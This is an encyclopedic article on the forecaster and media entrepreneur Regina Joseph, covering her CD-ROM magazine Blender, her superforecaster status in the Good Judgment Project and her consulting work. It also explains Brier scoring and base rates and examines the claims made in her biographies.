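# Regina Joseph: career from Blender magazine to superforecasting and Pytho

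## Who is Regina Joseph, and what is a superforecaster?

Regina Joseph is an American media entrepreneur, geopolitical forecaster and researcher on human judgment. In 1994 she founded Blender, a magazine on CD-ROM. In the 2010s she became a "superforecaster", a research team's name for the most accurate participants in a large forecasting contest funded by US intelligence. She runs Sibylink, a foresight and training consultancy in The Hague and New York, and co-founded Pytho, a decision-science firm in New York, with her research partner Pavel Atanasov.

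### Education and career in outline

Joseph graduated from Hamilton College in New York State in 1987. *Regina Joseph*, a profile on the website of the School of International Futures (SOIF), lists a bachelor's degree in English (magna cum laude, with membership of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa) and a master's degree in international relations from New York University (NYU). It gives no year for the master's degree.

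After college and before starting her career, Joseph held a Thomas J. Watson Fellowship, which pays new graduates to spend a year abroad on a project they choose, without a final assessment. She spent the year trying to trace the origins of the tarot deck and its influence on literary history and Carl Jung's archetypes. According to Hamilton College's *50 years of Watson Fellows*, she travelled through almost every country in Western Europe, then to India, Thailand, Malaysia, Nepal and Burma. She had wondered why so many intelligent people believed in the cards' power, and then found that the deck seemed to have no clear origin.

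She told the college that the project was partly about how people use divination to "seek out certainty in uncertain times", and that her later work relates to it. The Watson Foundation's *Regina Joseph*, the page for an interview marking the fellowship's fiftieth anniversary, also connects the fellowship to her profession. The connection is plausible, but she made it some thirty years later, when she already had a reputation as a forecaster.

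The outline below combines SOIF's profile with two later accounts: the biography *Regina Joseph* from NECE (a European network for citizenship education) and the page where Pytho sells her forecasting courses.

| Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Graduates from Hamilton, then takes up the Watson Fellowship | Hamilton College |
| 1994 | Founds Blender | NECE |
| Before 2014 | Senior vice president at companies including Sony and Liberty Global; senior research fellow at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank | NECE |
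| From 2012 | Counts herself a top-ranked superforecaster | Pytho |
| From 2014 | Works through her consultancies, Sibylink and Pytho | NECE |
| 2015 | Launches a Futures Lab at NYU | SOIF |
| 2016 | Launches a forecasting tournament across Dutch government agencies | SOIF |
| 2022 | Develops training for INFER, a US government forecasting platform, and completes the research project Human Forest | NECE |

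### Forecasting tournaments and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for dated, checkable events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The tournament that matters for Joseph's career ran from 2011 to 2015 with backing from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

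Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, recount how it worked. IARPA paid five university groups to predict hundreds of outcomes of the kind that intelligence analysts deal with, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. Each group could use whatever mix of methods it liked, and only accuracy counted. The Good Judgment Project, under the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won in all four years with forecasts from volunteers around the world. (Tetlock and Mellers are among the article's authors, so this is the winners' own account.)

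The questions asked about specific events within set periods. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers tried to pick ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. In *Super Forecasting* (2022), an interview on The Futurists podcast, Joseph explained that the date matters because a pundit who predicts a recession will eventually be right, but the prediction is useless if the recession comes fifteen years late.

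She similarly pointed out that people mean different things by "likely," and she told The Futurists that forecasters who use words instead of numbers lose something like 20% in accuracy. That figure is her recollection of side experiments during the tournament. Kokotajlo reports that superforecasters' accuracy fell when researchers rounded their probabilities to coarser steps (to the nearest tenth, according to a later correction to the post), so the finer distinctions evidently carried some information.

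The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For an event that either happens or does not, one codes the outcome as 1 or 0, subtracts it from the stated probability and squares the difference. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Take a forecast of 70%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
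- If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Anyone who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything therefore ends up with 0.25, a convenient mark to beat.

Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, which gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she states 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score she would get by stating 50%.

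Published Brier scores can be misread because they don't all use the same scale. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including "it does not happen". The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that the two errors on a yes-or-no question are always equal, so the original formula gives exactly double the simple version's score and runs from 0 to 2. The Good Judgment Project used the original formula, which gives 0.18 to a 70% forecast that comes true and 0.50 to a 50% forecast.

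### What the label "superforecaster" means

Each year the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. The title therefore depended on accuracy relative to the other volunteers, not on an absolute standard. The volunteers were not representative of the public. By Kokotajlo's figures, 83% were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training.

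With thousands of entrants, some will finish near the top by luck, but pure luck would not produce the consistency that Kokotajlo reports. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65. In the second year, the best individual scored 0.14 on the doubled scale, while giving even odds to every possible answer would have scored 0.53. A forecaster who always stated 93% confidence and was right 93% of the time would score about 0.13.

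Superforecasters stand out partly because of temperament and partly because of method. Mellers and colleagues found better accuracy among volunteers who did well on tests of inductive and numerical reasoning, knew more about politics and were more willing to revise their opinions. They also found that more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and the elite teams came from reducing noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgments. They had expected these measures to work mainly by curbing biases.

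Superforecasters can still be wrong about particular events. Joseph has said that before the 2016 US presidential election she told a European political adviser she could not imagine Donald Trump winning, a view she later blamed on her bias as a native New Yorker. She revised her forecast after the FBI reopened its inquiry into Hillary Clinton, but too little and too late to earn a good score.

Some sources overstate the government's role in the superforecaster label. The Watson Foundation calls Joseph a "US government-designated Superforecaster", and European Forum Alpbach's 2023 speaker biography, *Regina Joseph*, credits her with a "government-vetted" record. An intelligence agency did fund the contest and set its rules, but the research team chose the superforecasters and coined the name, which is now a trademark of Good Judgment Inc. Comparisons with intelligence analysts also need care.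 Tetlock has said that the project beat a prediction market of analysts with classified information by 25% or 30%, but that result compares pooled forecasts and does not show that any one superforecaster would outdo any one analyst.

The label "superforecaster" also no longer marks the upper limit of forecasting skill. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI agents equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

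### Base rates and reference classes

Joseph told The Futurists that in her research "the base rate is everything". A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. If, hypothetically, 12 of 40 comparable ceasefires had collapsed within a year, the base rate would be 30%, and a forecaster would start there before considering what is distinctive about the current one. Psychologists call this starting point the outside view, and the particulars of the case the inside view.

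In the interview she worked through the question of whether Facebook would sell ten million virtual-reality headsets by Christmas 2021. She would start by looking up sales for earlier years. She and Atanasov follow a "rule of ten", in which they gather data for ten past units of time to look for a pattern. The figure given in the conversation for 2020 was 5.5 million, so sales would have to grow by about four-fifths to reach ten million. She would then adjust her forecast by looking at prices, sales of similar devices and other products from the same manufacturer. Sales figures for successive years show a trend, not a base rate. To get a base rate, she would have to find how often sales had grown by at least that much in past years, and the answer could change if she counted game consoles as well as headsets.

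Choosing the comparison is the hard part, and it is harder in geopolitics than in consumer electronics. A psychiatrist can draw on records of thousands of patients, but an analyst forecasting how the Syrian civil war will spill over Syria's borders has only a limited number of earlier wars to compare it with, and they differ from it and from each other. Mellers and colleagues make the same point about forecasting whether Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, for which the Cuban Missile Crisis is a precedent of sorts, from a very different time.

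Still, even rough comparisons seem to help. The Good Judgment Project asked trained forecasters to note which of the principles they had learned they used for each forecast. According to Kokotajlo, the use of comparison classes was the only one that had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. The correlation relies on forecasters' own accounts of their reasoning, so it cannot show that looking up precedents caused the better forecasts. But it fits Joseph's emphasis on this step, which she and Atanasov later made the basis of Human Forest.

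### Strategic foresight and probability forecasting

Much of Joseph's work is in strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform policy. Its practitioners often write scenarios of several ways a situation might develop, and they need not attach a probability to any of them. They aim to prepare an organisation for more than one future, or to help it bring about a better one. Probability forecasters answer narrower questions, and their answers are scored.

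Each approach has a weakness that the other partly makes up for. Nobody can give a scenario a Brier score, so a foresight team may never learn whether its work was good. A vivid story can also seem more probable than it is. Tournaments suit questions that resolve soon, but governments often want help with events five, ten or twenty years ahead. Geopolitical events appear somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead and much less so at those longer ranges. According to the copy of Wikipedia's *Superforecaster* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the counter-terrorism specialist Suzanne Raine also objects that superforecasting puts too much weight on what is going to happen and too little on how the future can be changed.

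In practice the two overlap. In its first year, the Good Judgment Project trained some volunteers in scenarios, with exercises on hidden assumptions, causal drivers and best and worst cases, and others in probability. It later merged the two courses. Joseph also combines them. SOIF describes Sibylink as providing strategic foresight through forecasting tournaments, among other means. In a testimonial for Pytho, Marcel Mennen of the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment wrote that she had trained over 100 people from Dutch ministries, research institutes and companies in "strategic foresight", and praised the course for improving their forecasting skills. A testimonial on a sales page is weak evidence that the training worked, but it shows that even people who have taken the course use the terms loosely.

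### The sources on her career

Most of the public information about Joseph's career comes from Joseph. The fullest accounts are short biographies on the websites of organisations that hosted or employed her, and speakers normally supply the information for such texts. Several make the same claims in nearly the same words, so their agreement is weak evidence that the claims are true. The next largest group is interviews, including the Futurists episode and *Geopolitical Forecasting*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. These are most useful for how she explains her methods. Hamilton College's article is closer to journalism, and its writer attributes the claim that Blender was the first of its kind to Joseph instead of stating it as fact.

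In *Modernizing Analytical Training for the 21st Century*, Joseph (2015) discussed senior US intelligence leaders' doubts about whether experts make the best forecasters, and placed more of the blame on cultural and bureaucratic obstacles inside the agencies.

Fewer records are independent or formal. In its entry on her, the Wikipedia article on superforecasters cites a November 1995 issue of *New York Magazine* and two patent applications, one on crowd-sourced analysis that allows for bias and the other on finding reference classes and calculating base rates. There are also a few research papers. She did not set the dates on documents like these, and a patent filing is good evidence of who claimed an invention and when, though not of how well it works.

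The biographies also disagree on dates. NECE says she taught at NYU before 2014, but SOIF, in a text written no earlier than November 2016, describes her as a current member of the NYU faculty who launched the Futures Lab in 2015. SOIF's version seems safer because it is more specific and closer to the events. NECE may have used 2014, the year it gives for her consultancies, as a dividing line. The sources also differ on when she began working as a trainer. She told The Futurists that she had been developing training programmes since 2012, while according to Pytho's page the system has been in use since 2014. Those dates are compatible if she spent the first two years on development.

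## What did she do in digital media, and was Blender the first digital magazine?

Joseph worked as a journalist before becoming a founder. Billboard (1994), previewing Blender that April, gave her age as 28 and described her as a former music editor of Spin who had also written for the trade weeklies Adweek and Mediaweek. SOIF's later biography lists different employers, including Forbes, Hearst and Time Warner. The lists may both be right, since SOIF covers her whole career and mostly names parent companies, but neither dates any job. Billboard's list is better supported because it was published at the time and Adweek and Mediaweek belonged to the same group as Billboard.

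### How Blender began

By March 1994 Joseph had enough of a first issue to show Billboard's reporter. The magazine had three full-time staff: Joseph as editor in chief, the programmer David Cherry, and an art director whom she described only as very well known in music video. Later accounts list Cherry and Jason Pearson as her co-founders, so Pearson may have been the unnamed art director. Freelancers with notebooks and camcorders helped Joseph write and film the contents.

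The publisher was Felix Dennis, a British magazine owner who later founded the men's magazine Maxim, and accounts differ on how much credit he and Joseph each deserve. Her biographies present Blender as her creation, and in one version she recruited Dennis as well as the two co-founders. *A Magazine You Can't Bend* (Smith, 2016), a history of magazines on disc, presents Blender as Dennis's venture, launched by his company and funded with $5 million of his own money, and does not mention Joseph. The best evidence for her side is the Billboard preview, which shows her explaining the design of a working product months before the launch. That supports her claim to have led the magazine editorially, though Cherry built the software and Dennis paid for it.

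Billboard expected Blender to be a monthly starting in the autumn. The first issue is usually dated to August 1994, and Ad Age and The New York Times ran articles about the magazine in October and November.

### How an issue worked

A CD-ROM is a compact disc that holds computer data. In *The CD-ROM 'magazine'*, deGruchy put its capacity at about 650 megabytes, or 360,000 pages of text, which left room for sound and short video clips. Readers could use the disc on a computer without a network connection.

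Joseph thought most CD-ROMs suffered because people from computing, not media, had made them. She told Billboard that newcomers found the discs intimidating and needed a familiar structure. Blender therefore kept the three parts of a printed magazine, with short items at the front, longer features in the middle and reviews at the back. Readers could click arrows to turn the pages, click a video screen or flashing text to start a segment, or return to the table of contents at any time. The team first developed it for the Macintosh. Promotional material catalogued by the Computer History Museum as *Blender CD-ROM Entertainment Magazine for Windows & MAC* suggests there was also a Windows version by about 1995.

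The preview issue had a layered feature on the Scottish band Teenage Fanclub. Readers could stop after the article or go on to clips of individual members, their biographies, a discography and a tour of the band's hometown. In an interview with the film director Tamra Davis, the questions appeared as text and she answered on video. Joseph justified this format by arguing that writing about rap, for example, can never fully convey how the words sound.

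In *OldStand*, a column on old music magazines, McMillan revisited the May 1995 disc. He found video interviews with the cartoonist Art Spiegelman and the singer Damon Albarn, and 25 record reviews, each with two song samples. He thought the reviews were generally poor but the samples generous, because it was hard then to hear a record before buying it.

Blender is also remembered for games and very short articles, but the best description of these comes from a later editor, Dale Hrabi, who was editor-in-chief by January 1997. That month, he said in Mr. Media's *Remember the Blender mag CD-ROM and editor Dale Hrabi?* (1997) that people did not want to read more than 100 to 125 words on a screen. His staff were trying to "reinvent the magazine story as a game". The current disc had a generator of band names and a comparison of Star Wars with Star Trek in which coloured words opened video clips.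 Playing everything on it was meant to take six hours. Joseph's 1994 design already had clickable text and layers of video, but it isn't clear how much of the game element was hers.

### Earlier magazines on disc

Blender was not literally the first digital magazine, although NECE calls it "the world's first digital magazine" and the Watson Foundation uses nearly the same words. Softdisk, a magazine on floppy disk for Apple II owners, had been selling subscriptions since the early 1980s.

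SOIF adds that Blender came on CD-ROM, which suggests the narrower claim that it was the first CD-ROM magazine. That claim fails too. deGruchy called Nautilus, a disc from the Ohio company Metatec, the first, while Nisenholtz (1994), in *The Digital Medium Meets the Advertising Message*, gave the title to Newsweek. Frieze's *BLAM!* called the art magazine of that name the first CD-ROM 'zine, and the Los Angeles Times' *Magazine on CD Aimed at Music Buyers* (1995) called Medio, from Redmond, Washington, the first "real" one. Three of these four can be shown to be older than Blender, and a review by Rowe (1993), *News Junkie Toy Box*, helps to show this for Newsweek's disc.

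| Magazine | Contents | Evidence of its date |
|---|---|---|
| Nautilus | Articles, music videos, games and free software | deGruchy discussed a November issue with a showroom of 1994 cars, so late 1993 |
| Newsweek Interactive | Current affairs, quarterly | Rowe reviewed the first issue in December 1993 |
| Medio | News, entertainment and education for families | A year old in May 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times |
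| BLAM! | Art, essays and deliberately abrasive sound and graphics | Frieze's review has no date |

The Internet Archive dates another magazine on disc, the computer-games title Interactive Entertainment, to May 1994. Newsweek's disc still counts as a digital magazine, although Adweek reported before its launch that it would at first run only on a Sony multimedia player, with a version for other machines to follow.

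What remains for Blender is a claim about subject and purpose. Nautilus was largely a showcase for software, Newsweek's disc was an offshoot of a printed weekly, and Medio was a family title that relied heavily on Associated Press copy. Blender may well have been the first commercial magazine about pop culture to be conceived for CD-ROM from the start. BLAM! could dispute even that, depending on its date and on whether an underground art project counts as commercial. The press of the time is a poor guide. In May 1995 the Los Angeles Times described Launch, a new disc from Santa Monica, as the first such publication to focus on popular music, films and computer games, and a few paragraphs later listed Blender among the survivors already in the field. (It also placed Blender in San Francisco, when the magazine was based in New York.)

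Mosaic, the graphical browser that made the web popular by showing pages with pictures, came out in 1993, about a year before Blender, so the related claim that Blender came out before anyone had developed a graphical browser is wrong. A timeline from Poynter, the journalism institute, dates the founding of Netscape to 4 April 1994, five days before the date on Billboard's preview. It is fair to say that Blender appeared before most people had seen the web, when home connections were far too slow for its video.

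### The claim about advertising

NECE also credits Joseph with "the first forms of digital advertising". She planned for advertising from the beginning, telling Billboard that advertisers would support the magazine. Trade reports from 1994 list SonicNet, an online music service, and Time-Life with the electronics company Philips as early advertisers. Later lists add Calvin Klein, Apple, Toyota and Nike, but without similar trade reports to support them.

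Companies had been advertising on computer screens for years by then. In the summer of 1994, just before Blender appeared, Nisenholtz, who ran a multimedia group at the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather, published a short history of the business. He began with videotex, which sent text and simple graphics to screens in the home. Several American media companies launched videotex services in the mid-1980s and hired staff to sell advertising space on them, and the big agencies set up units to advise their clients. Consumers lost interest and the services closed, except Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears that began as one of these projects. Prodigy showed subscribers advertisements to offset part of the cost of the service, and in 1994 it was still the only online service to have adopted advertising broadly.

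Advertisements on disk were not new either. In the mid-1980s, Nisenholtz's agency helped The Equitable, a financial company, produce an interactive promotional diskette. He called it the first of its kind, though he had an interest in saying so. Ford, Buick and BMW later used disks to sell cars.

Blender was also not the first magazine on CD-ROM to carry advertising, because Newsweek's discs already had commercials for AT&T, IBM and Lincoln-Mercury. However, these were television spots that Newsweek had reprocessed, and deGruchy expected advertisements made specially for CD-ROM to be "just around the corner". Joseph's team may therefore have been among the first to sell magazine advertising designed for the medium. Nobody seems to have established whether Newsweek did so earlier.

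Her claim is stronger when Blender is compared with the web. HotWired, the website of Wired magazine, introduced the banner advertisement in the autumn of 1994, usually dated to October, though Smith says September. If Blender's first disc came out in August with advertisements on it, it preceded the banner by a month or two. But that would put Blender ahead of only one famous form of digital advertising, and Prodigy was earlier than both. Dave Goldberg, the founder of Launch, made a claim similar to the one in Joseph's biographies about his own magazine, which started the year after Blender. He said that people "had never seen advertising on their computer".

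### Praise and criticism

Dennis later wrote in his book *How to Get Rich* that he and the rest of the media loved Blender, that it "won a zillion awards" and that rivals came to look at it. He did not name the awards in that passage, and he was not a neutral judge. But he was explaining how he had lost money, so he had little reason to overpraise it.

The critic Scott Rosenberg was much less impressed. In *Getting New Music to Your Ears* (Rosenberg, 1995), he reviewed Blender and Launch together in June 1995 and called such magazines "an ad agency's dream and a consumer's nightmare". He thought Launch was worse. Its opening screen was a city covered in brand-name billboards, and commercials started by themselves if the reader was slow to click. Blender was "not quite so insidious" and its features had more depth, but it also showed slow readers many advertisements. He was more disturbed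 that it ran film trailers under the heading of movie reviews. Readers paid $49.95 for five issues of Blender, about $10 each, compared with $6 an issue for Launch by subscription.

Billboard's preview supports part of his complaint. Joseph had said that record labels were happy to supply promotional clips for articles, and the reporter observed that the magazine could help sell albums. McMillan also found a film trailer on the May 1995 disc. The companies under review were therefore providing some of the magazine's content for free, and a reader could not easily tell the journalism from the promotion, though this does not prove that anyone bought favourable coverage.

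Blender's makers had a reasonable case for using the clips. Cherry had told Billboard that a description of music can convey only so much, and that readers who could hear it could make an informed choice. Hrabi made the same point to Mr. Media in 1997. A sample does let readers check a critic's judgment, even if the record label chose the song. The argument is weaker for a trailer, which is entirely an advertisement, and it doesn't justify the term "movie reviews".

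Rosenberg's other objection, which mattered more in the end, was that he had found better music journalism on the web, in a magazine called Addicted to Noise. He had also found useful recommendations there from a free automated service that had started at MIT.

### Why the discs stopped

Dennis stopped producing the CD-ROM edition in 1997, and the last disc came out in June. Sources differ on whether there were 14 or 15 issues. Either total works out to only about five discs a year, so Blender never became the monthly that Billboard had announced.

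If all of Dennis's $5 million went into the discs, he lost more than $330,000 on each one, or spent that much before income if the $5 million was his total outlay. By comparison, Launch's first issue brought in just over $100,000 from advertisers, who paid $2,500 per megabyte. The audience was also limited. At the start of 1995 the United States had about 15.9 million computers with CD-ROM drives, and only some of their owners wanted to read a magazine that way. The film critic Ty Burr pointed out that they would be giving up the printed magazine, which is "disposable, portable, malleable".

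Blender later acknowledged on its website that the internet had eclipsed its way of reaching readers. Launch's founders had expected this. By May 1995 they had a website and were waiting until they could deliver the whole magazine online. Dennis tried Blender in other electronic forms, then relaunched it in 2001 as a printed music magazine, which lasted until 2009. Most people remember this print version, which began years after Joseph had given up the editorship.

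### After Blender

She was editor in chief in April 1994 and Hrabi held the post by January 1997, but it is unclear exactly when she gave it up.

The years that followed are the least documented part of her career. NECE gives no dates, divisions or duties for her senior vice-president posts at Sony and Liberty Global, an international cable and telecommunications group, and because it says "companies like", it is unclear how many such posts she held. SOIF's older biography mentions neither company and credits her with "many technical firsts" in digital media and telecommunications without naming any. European Forum Alpbach says only that her work "has served Sony", which could describe a consultant as well as an executive.

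The only source for these job titles is a speaker's biography. It is plausible that a digital-media founder of the mid-1990s would move into senior jobs at an electronics company and a cable company, since both needed people who understood interactive media. A company announcement or trade report from the time would establish whether she held the titles, and such senior appointments often led to one.

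## How did she become a superforecaster, and what did she do at Clingendael and NYU?

Joseph's career becomes easier to date in the early 2010s, when she was working at the Clingendael Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in The Hague, and forecasting as a volunteer for the Good Judgment Project. Almost every later biography mentions the title she got from the project, "superforecaster".

### How the competition worked

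IARPA called its programme Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Joseph told The Futurists that it grew out of concern about why the intelligence agencies had failed to foresee events such as the 11 September 2001 attacks. IARPA gave the five university groups the same questions and scored all the groups by the same measure.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons (September 2011 to April 2012 and June 2012 to April 2013). Volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed. The project averaged each person's Brier score over days as well as questions, so someone who was right from the first week did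 better than someone who was right only in the last week.

Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Those who forecast at least 25 questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second. The payment didn't depend on accuracy, but leader boards gave them a reason to try harder.

A member of the team told Knowledge at Wharton that the researchers didn't really know how to improve forecasts, so they ran experiments. In the first season they randomly assigned 2,246 volunteers to twelve conditions, combining three training options (none, or about 45 minutes on either scenarios or probability) with four ways of working. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of others' forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25. The rest traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts on an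 event and the price serves as its probability.

When the season ended, the project put the five best forecasters from each condition, 60 people in all, into five teams of twelve. These first superforecasters did not necessarily have the 60 best scores overall, because each had competed only against people in the same condition. An untrained volunteer working alone could qualify with a score that would not have qualified someone on a trained team.

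The university groups competed for only two seasons before IARPA stopped funding the other four, so the project's wins in the third and fourth years came without those rivals. The project kept growing. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, a radio interview with Tetlock and Elaine Rich, a pharmacist who had become a superforecaster, inspired 20,000 people to sign up for the fourth year. Many gave up when they saw how much work it took, and about 5,000 remained at the end.

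### What the project found

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of pooling forecasts was on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. It beat the other university groups by 40% and the simple average of the project's own control group, untrained people working alone, by 60%. The researchers credit about 10% each to better recruits, to training, and to teams and markets. The largest gain, 35% over a plain average, came from the statistics used to combine the forecasts.

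Part of that gain came from "extremizing", which means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence usually justifies a higher figure. One way to extremize is to convert the average into odds, raise the odds to a power greater than one and convert the result back into a probability. For example, with a power of 2, an average of 70% becomes odds of 2.33, which are squared to give 5.44, or a forecast of about 84%.

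The table gives average Brier scores from the second season, on the scale from 0 to 2, for questions that were open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
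| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. People could choose which questions to answer, so superforecasters might have scored better partly by picking easier ones, but they were still much more accurate when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this.

As a group, the first season's winners did not slip back towards the average in the second season, as they should have if they had simply been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same result two years in a row. Kokotajlo found that about 30% of superforecasters lost their status from one year to the next. Both findings can be true, because individuals can drop out of the top 2% while the group's average holds up, and the project had given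 the group an advantage by putting its members in teams together. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the superforecasters would have done without the label.

### Joseph's selection and her consulting role

Pytho dates Joseph's superforecaster status to 2012. If that is correct, she was among the original 60, because the project could not have chosen anyone before its first season ended that April. There is no public record of her scores, her rank or the condition she forecast in. Scores have been published for a few other forecasters, including Doug Lorch, who had the best score of the second season. The superforecaster average is only a reasonable guess at her accuracy.

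Some of her biographies make the title sound more official than it is. NECE refers to a "certified track record" without saying who certified it, and the Watson Foundation uses the phrase "US government-designated". Neither makes clear that the researchers gave out the label and the government only paid for their work, through a contract with the universities of Pennsylvania and California. The team's article carries a disclaimer that its views are not IARPA's official policy. CSIS's wording, "Good Judgment Project superforecaster", is accurate.

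SOIF adds that she was a senior consultant on the project's research team. It doesn't say when, whether she advised on training, questions or something else, or whether she was still competing at the time. Her name is not on either of the 2014 papers, although Pavel Atanasov, her later partner at Pytho, co-wrote the longer one with twelve others. Consultants often aren't listed as authors, so her absence doesn't count against the claim.

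### A professional among amateurs

When the hosts of The Futurists suggested that Tetlock's forecasters weren't experts, Joseph objected that "some of us actually do this for a living". She said she had already been building a futures division at one of Europe's largest foreign-policy think tanks to make geopolitical predictions. She said a few other superforecasters had similar jobs, but most did not work in the field. In her view, superforecasters shared a liking for numbers, and they did well on tests of numeracy and spotting patterns in number series.

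SOIF gives her title at the think tank, Clingendael, as Senior Research Fellow, Future Security Foresight. Kris Yotam's wiki describes her as a senior research fellow in defence and security who led the futures division. The wiki's source is *Clingendael Futures*, a document credited to Joseph, so it does not independently confirm that she led the division. The division's size, start date and forecasting record are undocumented. She had probably left by September 2015, when the biographical note on one of her articles mentioned Sibylink and NYU but not Clingendael.

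Her degree in international relations and her job in foresight complicate the popular story that gifted outsiders beat the professionals, though one of the hosts pointed out that knowing how to forecast is not the same as being an expert on defence or intelligence. Her example suggests that it is more useful to distinguish people by whether they make and check numerical forecasts than by their occupation.

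### Her case for retraining analysts

Joseph argued for such habits in a 2015 article for the International Relations and Security Network (ISN), an information service at ETH Zurich. The article came out soon after the CIA's director, John Brennan, announced a plan to remove the barriers between the agency's spies and analysts.

Joseph compared the project's results with the views of Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst who wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer thought that expertise was not enough and that analysts should keep challenging their own assumptions. He also thought that teaching them about their biases would not make them more accurate, and that trying to measure their accuracy was pointless when world affairs were so uncertain. Joseph thought the project had proved him right about challenging assumptions but wrong about teaching analysts about bias and measuring their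 accuracy. She concluded that agencies should train analysts, put the best in teams and track their accuracy.

The evidence supports her on measurement, since the project scored thousands of people and found differences that lasted. The evidence on bias is weaker. The project's course warned people about overconfidence and confirmation bias, but it also taught them to look up reference classes and average several estimates. Trained volunteers did better in both seasons, but the experiment can't show which part of the course helped. Heuer could still be right that merely knowing about one's biases doesn't help much.

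Joseph also went too far when she wrote that the project had substantiated Tetlock's theory that selected generalists outdo experts. The theory came from an earlier study in which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. He had to promise them anonymity, and there was no contest to win. Tetlock and colleagues say the study was not designed to bring out people's best performance. The later tournament rewarded accuracy, but it compared forecasting methods, not generalists with specialists.

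In the rest of the article, Joseph argued that agencies would find it hard to change. Analysts work on narrow subjects and rarely have to step back from them. Agencies keep information in separate compartments, which prevents the kind of teamwork that helped the volunteers, and experts with interests to protect resist being replaced by a process. She added that analysts needed better software to filter the growing mass of open-source, or publicly available, information. (SOIF lists another of her ISN articles on that subject, *Open Source Indicators and Asymmetric Advantage in Security Planning*.) But she argued that as agencies came to rely on algorithms, they would need human analysts "front and center" to make up for the limits of computation.

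Her pessimism about the agencies was justified. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) found that they had struggled to use crowd forecasts systematically in their analysis. Still, nobody could score her own forecast, because she wrote that early 2015 "could represent a watershed moment" without giving a probability. Tournaments are meant to discourage this kind of wording.

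### Did the volunteers beat the analysts?

Her article also repeated the project's most famous result, that its forecasters, using only open sources, surpassed analysts with access to classified information. In the usual version, the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst. Kris Yotam's wiki traces that claim to a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius and notes that some sources have overstated the advantage.

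The figure is roughly right, but it covers more than superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with the intelligence community's internal prediction market on 139 questions. The project's best method averaged 0.15 and the market 0.23, so the project's score was about 35% lower. That method pooled forecasts from the project's volunteers, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters. It also used the kind of statistical weighting that had greatly improved accuracy elsewhere, so the gap reflects the formula as well as the forecasters.

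However, the analysts' score was a market price, not the judgment of a typical analyst. Researchers disagree about whether the market did better or worse than the agencies' ordinary work. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked five analysts to read intelligence reports and put numbers on what the reports implied. They concluded that the market was significantly more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that their data could not settle the matter.

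The comparison did not measure how a pool made up only of superforecasters would do against the market. Defenders of the original claim can fairly infer that such a pool should have beaten the market too, because superforecasters were much more accurate than the other volunteers.

### Sibylink's tournaments

Joseph introduced governments to the tournament method through Sibylink. SOIF lists the Dutch foreign and justice ministries, NATO and the United Nations among the organisations she has advised and trained, and NECE also lists the US Marine Corps. By 2015 she had also co-founded Super-Powered, which produced "analytical media" and had a YouTube show.

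Her first tournaments at Sibylink included some for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that monitors elections and conflicts. They took place before November 2016, when she launched one for Dutch government agencies as part of Sibylink's foresight training. Tournaments suit training because participants find out how well they have done. But these tournaments' questions, participant numbers and scores are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone's forecasting improved.

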